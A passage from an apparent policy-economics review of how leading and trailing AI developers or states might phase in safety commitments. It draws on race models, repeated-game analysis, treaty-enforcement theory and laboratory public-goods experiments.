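Subversion appears only once the gap exceeds about 0.13, slightly less than the boost from racing. If the gap is smaller, pausing while the follower sprints is not worthwhile for the leader, but at a gap of 0.2 it is. The follower's sprint then raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, but the leader still wins more often than not. The risk of catastrophe in this case is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race.

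The further behind the follower is, the worse a catastrophe would have to be before it would join a pause. Racing endangers the follower only if it wins, and a follower that is far behind would have lost most of the races it wins if it had paused instead, so it has little to lose by racing.

The follower also pauses when the cost is above the top of the Subversion range, and a smaller prize can have the same effect. With a gap of 0.2, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which the follower pauses from 3.6 to 2.2. Doubling the uncertainty lowers it to 1.6, because neither side can then count on a sprint to decide the race. Governments cannot do much about uncertainty, but a leader could reduce the winner's advantage by sharing the benefits of its AI or by giving credible assurances about how it would treat the loser. This is a reason to include support in a staggered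 agreement, provided it makes second place more bearable without making the follower's sprint faster.

Shrinking the gap also ends Subversion, but whether this helps depends on how bad the two states think a catastrophe would be. Suppose that a grace period cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. If the states put the harm from a catastrophe at 2, the leader stops pausing and both race. If they put it at 3, a joint pause becomes possible, but only if they trust each other.

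Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing opinion polls, open letters, the safety summits that began in 2023 and the new government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. The model assumes that both states perceive the same cost, but Chan's reporting suggests that Chinese policymakers think the danger is distant. If only the leader becomes more afraid, it pauses while the follower keeps racing, which again produces the Subversion outcome.

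When both states "pause" in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but with perfect safety. The "pause" is therefore careful development rather than a moratorium, and the model compares it with hasty development. A follower that joins the pause can expect to lose more slowly. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats the whole contest as one decision, and they suggest that a state might pause only until further safety work is worth less to it than getting ahead.

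### Punishing broken promises but not refusals

Neither of these models lets a player make a promise and then break it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies optional promises with a penalty for breaking them. Companies race in pairs towards a large prize, over 100 rounds in the main example. In each round, a company can pay to act safely and move forward one step, or act unsafely for free and move one and a half steps. If an unsafe company wins, a disaster may wipe out its own gains.

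Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 companies that tend to copy whatever earns others more, rather than reasoning their way to an equilibrium. They then calculate which strategies are common in the long run. This evolutionary model is better suited to an industry in which firms imitate successful rivals than to a negotiation between two governments.

If the risk of disaster is below one in three, the two companies are jointly better off developing unsafely, because they gain more than they lose by moving one and a half times as fast. If the risk is above about 78 per cent, safe development prevails without intervention. Between these levels, both companies would do better if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

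Before the race, each company can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both offer. Some companies commit and keep their word, and some of these also punish a partner that cheats. Others commit and cheat. The rest refuse to commit and can act safely or unsafely without penalty. Punishment slows the cheater, from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 in the main example.

When a company punishes a peer for cheating, it also loses some of its own speed. If it loses only 0.3 of a step, companies that commit, keep their word and punish cheats come to dominate in the lower part of the middle range of risk. Near the top of the middle range, companies that act safely without committing dominate instead. If punishing takes away a whole step, the punisher stops moving while the cheat still moves forward slowly, so some cheats survive. Sanctions that hurt the sender as much as the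 target have the same weakness.

An outside institution is not in the race, so it can punish companies without falling behind. Han and colleagues find that this produces similar results to peer punishment, with less unsafe behaviour in the middle range and no loss of useful risk-taking where the risk is low. Punishing all unsafe behaviour, whether or not a company had promised anything, also suppressed that useful risk-taking. A weaker penalty suppressed it less but also did less to make companies safe in the middle range.

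Leaving refusers unpunished mostly does not lead to free-riding in this model, because companies that keep their commitments act unsafely towards anyone who has not made one. A refuser therefore faces a rival that is just as fast, and gains nothing from anyone's restraint. Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety in a version where players act safely whether or not there is a commitment, so this conditional response may not be the only thing that limits free-riding.

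A leader-first agreement removes the protection because the leader acts safely before the follower's duty begins, while the follower can still withdraw without penalty. To fix this, the agreement could end the leader's duty if the follower withdraws before its own duty begins, or it could treat early withdrawal as a breach, so that the penalty applies.

The main limit on applying these results to AI safety is that the modeled disaster harms only the company that took the risk. A company that refused to commit would be much harder to leave alone if its AI could harm everyone. Han and colleagues also pair companies with equal abilities, so their model doesn't show how the lead affects cheating.

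### What the first defector gains

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers two powers that already have an agreement, each of which can break it in secret. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. Winning a race after the agreement collapses is worth U(W), and losing it is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first power to defect wins the race. The agreement is stable if

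U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The paper's example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. Defection then pays only if it gives the defector a better than 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance nearer to 50 per cent, because the other side can respond before the defector gets far ahead. The result is sensitive to how much the powers want to win. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent. If P(doom) is more than 1 − 1/U(W), defection never pays, however likely the defector is to win. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from its own inequality.)

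The same test can compare leader-first and follower-first designs. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader would win an open race 60 per cent of the time, and that defecting first adds 10 percentage points to either side's chance. A leader that defected first would then win 70 per cent of the time, and a follower that did so would win 50 per cent. Both are below 74 per cent, so an agreement that bound them on the same day would hold.

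If the leader goes first and the follower draws level during the grace period, both figures become 60. The follower is more tempted to defect than before, but the leader, which had the stronger temptation, is now less tempted, so the agreement is further from breaking. If the grace period lasts so long that the follower would win an open race 70 per cent of the time, the follower's figure is 80, and it will refuse to take up its duty. In a follower-first agreement, the leader keeps pulling ahead while the follower holds back. Once the leader would win an open race 80 per cent of the time, its figure is 90, and it has no reason to take up its own duty.

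On these numbers the leader-first order is more stable, provided the grace period ends before the follower gets well ahead. But the calculation sets the value of the agreement at 1 for both sides, and a leader giving away its lead may value the agreement less. If the agreement is worth only 0.9 to the leader, the leader's limit falls to 67 per cent, and with a figure of 70 it would defect on the first day.

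The paper does discuss unequal starting points when it asks whether a leader would sign. In the main example, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08. If P(doom) were 0.2, the figure would fall to 0.96 and the leader would sign. Otherwise, the paper suggests, the follower could offer it concessions. These would favour the leader, whereas a grace period would favour the follower. This result depends on the assumption that staying out means an open race. A follower that expects to lose such a race would sign an equal agreement without any inducement, but it might well need one if it could stay out and free-ride instead.

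The model's least realistic assumption, as the paper admits, is that defeat is as bad as catastrophe, because states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent. This correction matters most when P(doom) is low, because a failed defector then usually survives.

### Narrow leads, wide leads and ties

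A wide lead makes it easier for the leader to accept a safety duty first. Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the leader pauses against a racing follower only if it is well ahead. A grace period for the follower uses up the lead that allows the leader to keep to its duty alone. If that lead is only a few months at the start, the leader may have to abandon its duty before the follower's begins.

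The models disagree about how likely a follower that is far behind is to defect. By the first-defector test, it is the party least likely to cheat, since cheating would rarely win it the race. In the Leuven preprint, it is the hardest to restrain. The results differ because the models assume different payoffs for the follower when everyone complies. The hardware paper assumes that an agreement preserves the balance of power and is worth as much to the follower as to the leader. In the preprint, a follower with a gap of 0.2 that joins a winner-takes-all pause gets a 12 per cent chance of victory and otherwise nothing. The preprint's assumption is closer to how Salib expects China to see a deal that keeps it in second place. A follower with that view would probably use a grace period to speed up, and would need some stake in the outcome before it stopped.

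There is a little evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game where unsafe moves were faster but could lead to a setback for the winner. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and its statistical significance depended on which other variables the researchers included. Contrary to their prediction, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. This result counts against any plan that relies on greater danger to stop the follower, although the setback in the game harmed only the player who caused it.

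The models disagree most about what happens when developers are tied. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a developer with no lead takes no safety precautions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by letting two firms continually adjust their speed. In its model, disaster becomes possible when the most capable system gets ahead of safety research, and the danger grows as the gap widens. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can advance at the pace of safety research once they are level. In a middle range, either outcome is possible.

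In the model's cooperative equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety research and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. This is the same behavior as Subversion, but here it leads to joint restraint. The arrangement resembles a leader-first agreement whose grace period ends when the gap closes instead of on a fixed date. The follower's sprint does no harm in this model because only the most capable system creates risk. That assumption is generous, since a follower could release a dangerous system that a more careful leader had already learned to handle. If the assumption is wrong, a grace period reduces safety even when the follower later keeps its promise.

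Researchers also disagree about whether the two sides should know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues consider that knowledge dangerous, because teams that cannot respond to each other learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding new capabilities until deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In their earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent. When each firm learns of the other's decision only after a delay, both want to stop second, and each waits for proof that its rival has stopped. A leader-first agreement gives the follower that proof, but the leader has to stop without it, and its protection depends on how quickly it would notice if the follower did not stop in turn.

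## Repeated-game models: what different starting dates change

A developer that tests its models this quarter must decide next quarter whether to test again, and by then it may know what its rival did. Economists study this situation with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each period and can respond to what happened before. The simplest version ignores the size of the lead, but it isolates the effect of a later starting date on a promise.

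Suppose two developers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which, each period, they either comply with a safety duty or defect from it. A developer gets 5 if it defects alone, 3 if both comply, 1 if both defect and 0 if it complies alone. If there were only one period, each would defect, because 5 is better than 3 when the other complies and 1 is better than 0 when the other defects. Both would then get 1, when they could have had 3 by complying.

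Now let the periods continue without a known end. Both developers comply until one of them defects, and from then on both defect forever. The discount factor, *d*, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low for a developer that is impatient or expects the competition to end soon. Complying forever is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

Defecting now gives 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth

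5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A developer that cheats gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later period, so it complies only if its discount factor, the weight it gives the next period relative to the current one, is at least 0.5. Harstad (2024) reaches the same threshold in *On International Cooperation*, using different payoffs, for a climate treaty that collapses at the first breach. If the members' discount factor is below 0.5, the treaty has to require smaller emissions cuts.

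A "period" here is the time one side needs to notice a breach and respond. If that takes a year, *d* measures how much a developer values next year. If inspectors can cut it to a month, the same developer has a much higher *d* and may keep a promise it would otherwise have broken.

### The same duty, *k* periods later

Suppose the leader's duty begins at once and the follower's begins after *k* periods. During the grace period, the leader complies alone and gets 0, while the follower gets 5. After that, both get 3. If the leader refuses the deal, both race and get 1 in every period.

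It helps to convert each stream of payoffs into an average, meaning the constant payoff per period that would be worth the same. The leader's average is 3*d*ᵏ, because it gets nothing until period *k*. Its participation condition is therefore

3*d*ᵏ ≥ 1

The follower's average is 5(1 − *d*ᵏ) + 3*d*ᵏ, or 5 − 2*d*ᵏ. The table gives both averages for *d* = 0.9, along with the lowest discount factor at which each side would do its part.

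| Grace period (*k*) | Leader's average | Follower's average | Lowest *d* for the leader to join | Lowest *d* for the follower to comply when its duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | any | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 3.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 3.54 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 4.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.94 | 4.37 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

At *d* = 0.9 the leader tolerates at most ten periods. (The thresholds for ten and eleven periods both round to 0.90, but only the ten-period threshold is below 0.9.) Faster detection shortens each period, so the leader tolerates more periods, but the limit in months stays the same.

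The last column shows the central result. When its duty begins, the follower chooses between 3 in every period and 5 once and 1 afterwards, the same choice it would have faced on the first day without a grace period. The 5s it has already collected don't affect this choice, because it keeps them whether or not it complies. The grace period therefore makes joining more attractive but doesn't strengthen the incentive to comply.

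The grace period may not even have been needed to get the follower to join, because a follower that gets only 1 from an open race would sign an agreement that bound both sides immediately. The follower needs a grace period only if staying out is worth more than 3, perhaps because the leader would partly hold back anyway. A follower that expects 3.3 from staying out would join if the grace period lasted two periods. But if the leader would comply whatever the follower did, staying out would be worth 5, and no grace period could make joining worth as much. Amodei's first two steps put China in roughly this position while they last.

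The leader, by contrast, is most tempted to abandon its duty on the first day of the grace period, when the follower's compliance is furthest away, and less tempted with each period that passes. If it defects during the grace period, it gets 1 instead of 0 but loses that future compliance. In the race models, the leader also loses ground while it waits, so its temptation might not fall.

The analysis so far assumes the leader is certain that the follower will keep its word. A leader that is unsure has to allow for the chance that it will comply alone for one more period and then face an open race. At *d* = 0.9, a leader offered a grace period lasting three periods should accept if it thinks the follower is at least 22 per cent likely to comply, but for ten periods it would need to be 94 per cent sure. A short grace period can therefore work even between parties that hardly trust each other.

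Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which misplaced trust does the leader little harm. A leader with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader's payoff is about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced from the start. The leader in this example can respond at once, and it would lose more if it took months to notice that the rival was still racing.

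### What has to change before the follower's duty begins

A grace period can improve compliance only if something happens during it that changes the follower's choice at the end. The next table shows some possibilities, starting from the same payoffs.

| What has changed when the duty begins | Lowest *d* for the follower to comply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Complying costs the follower 0.5 less per period | 0.38 |
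| The leader pays the follower 0.5 per period while it complies | 0.38 |
| A breach brings a single penalty of 1 | 0.33 |
| The leader notices only half of all breaches | 0.67 |
| The follower has caught up, and cheating alone is worth 6 | 0.60 |

Lower safety costs are the most likely result of a grace period, because the leader spends it learning how to test. Harstad finds something similar for climate treaties. A country with plenty of renewable energy has less reason to burn coal, so the best self-enforcing treaty may require members to invest more in clean technology than would otherwise make sense, just to reduce the temptation to cheat later. It may also have to limit investment in technology that makes polluting more attractive. An equivalent AI agreement would require a follower to build its testing teams and monitoring systems during the grace period, and would limit how many chips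 it adds.

An unnoticed breach goes unpunished, so compliance also depends on detection. If the leader notices a breach with probability *q*, the condition becomes *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). A follower with a *d* of 0.9 complies if the leader notices at least 11 per cent of breaches, while one with a *d* of 0.6 complies only if the leader notices at least two-thirds. Installing monitors during the grace period would therefore matter most for compliance by the least patient followers.

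Penalties help only if the follower cannot escape them by withdrawing the day before its duty begins.

The leader pays for conditional aid, which makes the leader's own promise harder to keep. Paying 0.5 per period lowers the follower's threshold to 0.38 but raises the leader's to 0.63. Even so, aid can help the follower as much as a grace period does while leaving the leader better off. A grace period of three periods raises the follower's average payoff from 3 to 3.54 and lowers the leader's from 3 to 2.19. If both duties began immediately and the leader paid the follower 0.54 per period for as long as the follower complied, the follower would do just as well and the leader would keep 2.46. The follower would also have more to lose by cheating. The aid would still have to take a form that does not speed up the follower's research.

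Catching up has the opposite effect, and it is the change a grace period is most likely to produce unless someone plans for a different one. Time alone may have a similar effect. In Gan's model of a pause that binds both sides, the leader initially has 12 months to respond to secret work by the follower. A year later it has only 8.6 months, and deterring a breakout takes about 40 per cent more monitoring. These figures assume that the follower makes no progress during that year. If it did, the leader would have even less time.

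### Small steps instead of one long wait

The two sides could also divide the duty into small parts and take turns. In the opening case, the leader might hold its next model back for one week of testing, and the follower might then do the same. The leader would then move to two weeks and the follower would match it, continuing until both tested for three months. If the follower stopped matching, the leader would have given up about a week more than its rival, rather than a year of three-month delays.

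In the game above, complying alone lowers the leader's payoff by 1 per period compared with racing, so a grace period of three periods puts 3 at risk before the follower has done anything. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the duty, and the two developers take turns adopting one-tenth of the duty, only 0.1 is at risk at a time. Each completed step also gives both sides some evidence about whether the other will comply. The leader gets no such evidence during a grace period, because the follower has no duty yet.

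Gradual steps may be unavoidable if the parties cannot take them back. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study two players who can raise their level of cooperation in each period but never lower it. They give disarmament as an example, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. A player who has been cheated cannot withdraw cooperation it has already given, so it can retaliate only by withholding the next increase. If both sides moved to full cooperation immediately, neither would have an increase left to withhold, so neither could trust the other to make the move. Lockwood and Thomas trace the basic point to the economist Thomas Schelling, writing in 1960.

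In one example, full cooperation is 1 and the discount factor is 0.8. The best path that both players would stick to starts at 0.40 and then rises to 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 under the model's formula. Cooperation is at 0.69 after ten rounds and approaches 0.8 but never reaches it. It keeps rising because a last step would have no later step to enforce it. It stays below 1 because the mutual gain from one more step shrinks almost to nothing near full cooperation, while the benefit of skipping one's own step doesn't. With other payoffs, sufficiently patient players can approach full cooperation.

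They also compare players who move in turn with players who move together. Taking turns can never do better than moving together, but the difference disappears as the players become very patient. The order of moves may therefore matter less than the size of each move, at least between players with equal payoffs.

Many AI safety duties are easy to reverse. A developer that has been testing for three months can punish a rival's defection in the ordinary way, by stopping its own tests with its next release. The theory of irreversible steps fits better where a party hands over chips, lets inspectors see its methods or publishes its safety research. Lockwood and Thomas point to a different reason for phasing in reversible measures such as tariff cuts, which is that a small first cut changes the economy in ways that make the next one easier to keep. A first week of testing could likewise make later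 testing easier to keep up if it led the developer to hire testers and build tools.

Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, find another reason for small steps. In their bargaining model, either party can walk away at any time, and every concession increases what the other party would get by doing so. Walking away wastes some of the value an agreement would have preserved, but it can still be the better choice after a large concession, so the parties concede little by little. A leader that halts for a year makes a very large concession, because the follower can keep the ground it has gained if it leaves. Compte and Jehiel extend the argument to joint projects that one party could partly complete using what the others had already contributed. A follower that leaves with the leader's test suites and safety methods would be in much the same situation.

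Small steps also have drawbacks. They take time, during which most of the danger remains, and each side must see the other's step before it can respond. Some duties are also hard to divide into steps. A week of testing may find almost nothing, and a leader cannot learn much from inspectors who have access to only a tenth of a rival's data centres.

A compromise would keep the grace period but make the leader's duty depend on visible progress by the follower. The follower might register its chips in the first quarter, install monitors in the second and run a trial test in the third. If the follower missed any of these steps, the leader's duty would lapse. This would give the leader earlier warning than a promise that takes effect in month thirteen, though the follower could still complete every step and then refuse the duty itself.

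### Treaties that enforce themselves

No court can compel states to keep their promises, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that states must find it worthwhile to join and to comply. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that joining is the harder problem. A state can free itself of a treaty's duties by giving proper notice and leaving, so compliance rules achieve little unless something also deters states from leaving. The worst credible breach, in his account, is to behave like a state that never joined. Penalties large enough to deter that will also deter smaller breaches, so compliance comes "free-of-charge".

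Harstad thinks that compliance is usually harder to secure than participation. A state decides once whether to join but has to decide every day whether to comply, and a cheat can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. A state that stays out has no such advantage, because the others know from the start that it is out and contribute less. The game above supports this view. A developer with a *d* of 0.4 prefers joining, with a payoff of 3, to an open race, with a payoff of 1, but once inside it does better by cheating, with an average payoff of 3.4.

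Barrett's argument is particularly weak for staggered agreements. It depends on a state that leaves being no better off than one that never joined, but a follower that leaves at the end of its grace period is better off because it keeps what it gained while the leader was waiting. A penalty that persuaded it to join might therefore be too small to keep it in.

The punishment also has to be credible. Ending cooperation forever hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, and after a while both would want to start again. Barrett says that when parties can renegotiate in this way, the standard result that patient players can sustain full cooperation may fail with three or more players. In Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Co-operation*, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and may be only two for some problems and 200 or more for others.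 This favours agreements between two states over agreements among many companies, though there is no fixed number of parties above which full cooperation fails.

A shorter punishment may be enough. At *d* = 0.9, mutual defection must last at least two periods to outweigh the cheat's initial gain of 2. The parties could therefore agree in advance to suspend the treaty for two periods and then resume it. That threat is easier to believe than a threat never to cooperate again.

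Many environmental treaties have a minimum-participation clause, which brings the treaty into force only after enough states have joined. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why states that would like to free-ride accept such a clause. In their model, the clause lets some of the states form a coalition that benefits its members even though others stay out. The clause can also provoke resentment. In the experiment in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, the clause worked very well when everyone had to join. When the best coalition would have left some players free to benefit without contributing, participants often blocked that coalition.

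The clause removes the leader's risk of starting alone while the follower decides whether to sign. If the follower signs and later withdraws, the treaty is already in force, so the leader still needs a rule that releases it from the treaty in that case.

Trade penalties can still apply after the treaty starts. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat to restrict trade, combined with a minimum-participation clause, may sustain full cooperation. If the threat works, everyone joins and no restrictions are needed. But trade restrictions usually hurt both sides, so outsiders may not believe the threat. Barrett thinks it was credible in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer mainly because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. AI companies under a safety agreement might similarly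 fear losing customers to an unrestricted rival. Shutting the rival's models out of their markets would protect their own sales, which makes the threat more believable.

Two findings limit how much this helps a staggered agreement. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, model two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much environmental damage they suffer. An embargo on free-riders can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how different the groups are. Leading and following AI developers are unequal by definition, so results for identical countries may not apply to them. McEvoy finds in a working paper that when members have to pay for enforcement, fewer treaties are worth forming, but those that do form attract more members.

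Barrett also considers it unfair to punish a country that does damage but has no interest in preventing it, unless others compensate it for joining. If Chinese policymakers believe that dangerous AI is still distant, as Chan reports, they could say this describes China. Compensation would answer that complaint, but the promise to pay would also have to be enforced. In Barrett's analysis, payments alone hardly change what a treaty can achieve. He argues that in the Montreal Protocol, they shifted the problem from getting richer countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poorer countries to cut theirs.

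### If the race has a last round

All of these threats depend on there being a later period. Suppose the race to build a decisive AI system ends after ten rounds, and both sides know it. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. In the ninth, each knows the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens, so cooperating earns no reward and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both defect from the start. A grace period would make no difference, since the follower would never intend to comply.

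One answer is that nobody knows which round will be the last. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each one, so players could expect about nine rounds but never knew whether they were in the last. In the repeated game, an uncertain ending has the same effect as impatience. A 20 per cent chance of ending after each period reduces a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.72. This is still above 0.5, so cooperation survives, and it would survive until the chance of ending exceeded 44 per cent.

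The uncertain ending is harder on staggered agreements. At 0.72, the leader tolerates only three periods of grace instead of ten, and there is a 49 per cent chance that the race will end before a follower given those three periods has to do anything.

Uncertainty about which period will be the last also fails to prevent defection if the winner's prize is very large. Suppose the prize is 100, and defecting alone in the final round raises a developer's chance of winning it from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same 20 per cent chance of ending, the prize adds 5 to the value of defecting in any period, for a total gain of 7. The developer would lose future cooperation worth only 5.1, so it defects. Compliance would be possible again if the prize were below about 63. An agreement to share the benefits of winning could reduce the prize by that much, provided the loser believed the winner would honour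 the agreement.

A response that arrives before the finish can also stop the unravelling. Gan's model has only one round, in which complying is worth 2.5 to each side before the cost of monitoring, a successful secret breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A side that discovers the other's breakout in time restarts its own programme, because racing is worth more to it than the 0.6 it would get by waiting. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of discovery in time makes cheating no better than complying. At that level, a side that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, and a race remains a possible outcome if each side expects the other to cheat.

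The required speed of response depends on how quickly a breakout could decide the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that if verification were almost immediate, a cheater might have only hours to complete its decisive action. It would have far longer if checks took place every few months.

Fudenberg and Koh's model avoids the problem of the last round because it has no finishing line, and both firms keep earning profits until a disaster ends them. When each firm sees the other's speed and can respond immediately, a firm that cheats never gets a full period at 5. The threat of permanent racing can then sustain restraint whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, under conditions that cap the risk of disaster. If rivals see new capabilities only after a delay, moderate risk sustains restraint up to some maximum delay,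 while a high enough risk sustains it however long the delay.

Shared danger can help even when the game has a last round. If cheating in that round had more than a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that left the cheat with nothing, the expected payoff from cheating would fall below 3, and a developer would comply as long as it expected the other side to do so. Cooperation would then not unravel backwards from the last round. In earlier rounds a smaller chance of disaster would be enough, because the cheat would also lose its future profits. But the danger deters only developers who believe in it. A follower that thinks the chance is 5 per cent still expects 4.75 from cheating.

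The race may also get closer to ending during the grace period. The earlier result, that the follower faces the same choice whenever its duty begins, assumed that the race was expected to last equally long from either date. If the chance of the race ending in each period rose from 20 to 50 per cent during the grace period, the follower's effective discount factor would fall from 0.72 to 0.45. A follower that would have kept the duty on the first day would then break it when the grace period ended.

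## Laboratory experiments on moving first and contributing unequally

The models so far assume that each side considers only its own payoff, but many people will make a sacrifice if others do the same, and some will accept a loss to punish a person who takes advantage of them. If company executives and government officials act this way too, a leader that goes first might get more in return than the models predict. Economists test such behaviour by having volunteers play games for real money.

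The standard test is the public goods game. Suppose four players get 20 tokens each and privately decide how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor, while a token kept is worth 1 to its owner. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do. If all four do this, they end with 20 each instead of the 32 they would get by giving everything. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 44. A safety duty poses the same problem when the careful developer bears the whole burden and everyone benefits from fewer accidents.

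### Leaders who give first

In leadership experiments, one player gives first and the others see the amount before they decide. This doesn't change the payoffs, so a selfish follower still gives nothing. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Levati, 2007) nevertheless found that groups with such a leader contributed more than groups without one, especially if the leader could also exclude members. Contributions did not differ significantly between groups with one fixed leader and groups whose members took turns leading, which is mildly encouraging for an agreement built from small alternating steps. Many other experiments also found that a good example helps, though several found a weak effect or none.

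Groups with leaders did much better, but only a minority of groups managed to get a leader when they had to arrange it themselves. Players may see that the group needs a leader and still hope that someone else will bear the cost of leading.

The power to exclude is hard to reproduce in AI. A leader can cut a follower off from chips, test suites or customers, but it can't stop the follower from benefiting from fewer accidents.

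### When followers let the leader pay

Followers have less reason to match a leader whose contribution makes their own less necessary. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues studied this case in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (2009), with 192 students at the University of Nottingham who played in pairs for fifteen rounds. Each player had 17 tokens to divide between a private and a shared account, and the shared account paid less for each additional token. One player in each pair, the keener player, got more value from the shared account. Acting alone, the keener player would want 15 tokens there and the other player only 6.

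A selfish player who moves second contributes only enough to bring the account to the level they want. The keener player can exploit this by moving first and giving nothing, because the other player then has to supply 6 tokens.

| Who moves first | Total if both are selfish | Average total in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Both move together | 15 | 14.3 |
| The less keen player | 15 | 13.3 |
| The keener player | 6 | 10.2 |

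The total was lowest when the keener player moved first, as predicted, but moving first did not benefit the keener players, who earned an average of 1,203 points per round, compared with 1,289 when both players moved together. Some followers punished selfish leaders by giving less than was in their own interest, and about two-thirds of these punishments followed an opening gift of two tokens or fewer. Others rewarded leaders by giving more than they needed to. As players gained experience, punishment became more common and rewards less common.

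Gächter and colleagues also ran a version in which the less keen player wanted only 2 tokens in the account. A selfish keener player who moves first should then supply all 15 tokens, and the other should supply none. Play came very close to this, and the follower seldom contributed. The keener player earned 1,164 points when it moved first and 1,321 when it moved second, so it earned about 12 per cent less by going first.

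This result is discouraging for a leader that fears AI much more than its follower does. If Chinese policymakers think the danger is distant, as Chan reports, American developers that went first would be in the keener player's position, and China might leave the safety commitments to them. The experiment gives some support to having the less keen player go first. The total was then not significantly lower than when both moved together, and the players shared the cost more evenly than when the keener player led. But the experimenters imposed the order, whereas a follower that sees little danger could refuse to go first.

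The students also played with a randomly chosen partner in each round, so a follower who exploited a leader had little to fear from that leader later. An AI developer that follows has to deal with the same leader again.

The result applies more to some kinds of safety work than to others. Published safety research resembles tokens in the shared account, because a follower can use it and do less research of its own. But the leader's tests don't make the follower's models any safer, so a follower is more likely to free-ride on a leader that goes first with research than on one that goes first with testing.

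### Rich and poor players facing a shared disaster

In the games above, every token contributed does some good. But some dangers have a threshold, and a group that stops just short of it may lose everything. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game with such a threshold. Six players each start with €40 and give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If they give at least €120 in total, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, they have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the version.

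When the risk is 90 per cent, a player keeps €20 if the group shares the cost equally, but can expect only €4 if the group gives nothing. Even so, only about half of the groups facing this risk reached the target.

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) introduced rich and poor players in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. They put 240 students in groups of six and set the risk at 50 per cent. In the unequal groups, a computer made the choices for the first three rounds, taking €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. The poor players therefore had €28 when they began making their own choices, and the rich players had €40.

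If everyone then gave €2 a round, the group would succeed, and each rich player would end with €26 and each poor player with €14. But a poor player could also expect €14 if nobody gave anything, so equal shares offered the poor no gain. A rich player could expect €20 if nobody gave, and could therefore contribute up to €20, instead of the equal share of €14, without being worse off than in that case.

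Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal groups did. In another twenty groups, players could twice announce how much they meant to give. These pledges were not binding, but on average players gave almost exactly what they had announced. Seven of the ten equal groups and six of the ten unequal groups reached the target. With so few groups, the rise from two to six among the unequal groups could be due to chance. Talks between the United States and China might help in the same way, although governments would not be able to see whether everyone had kept their word, as the students could after each round.

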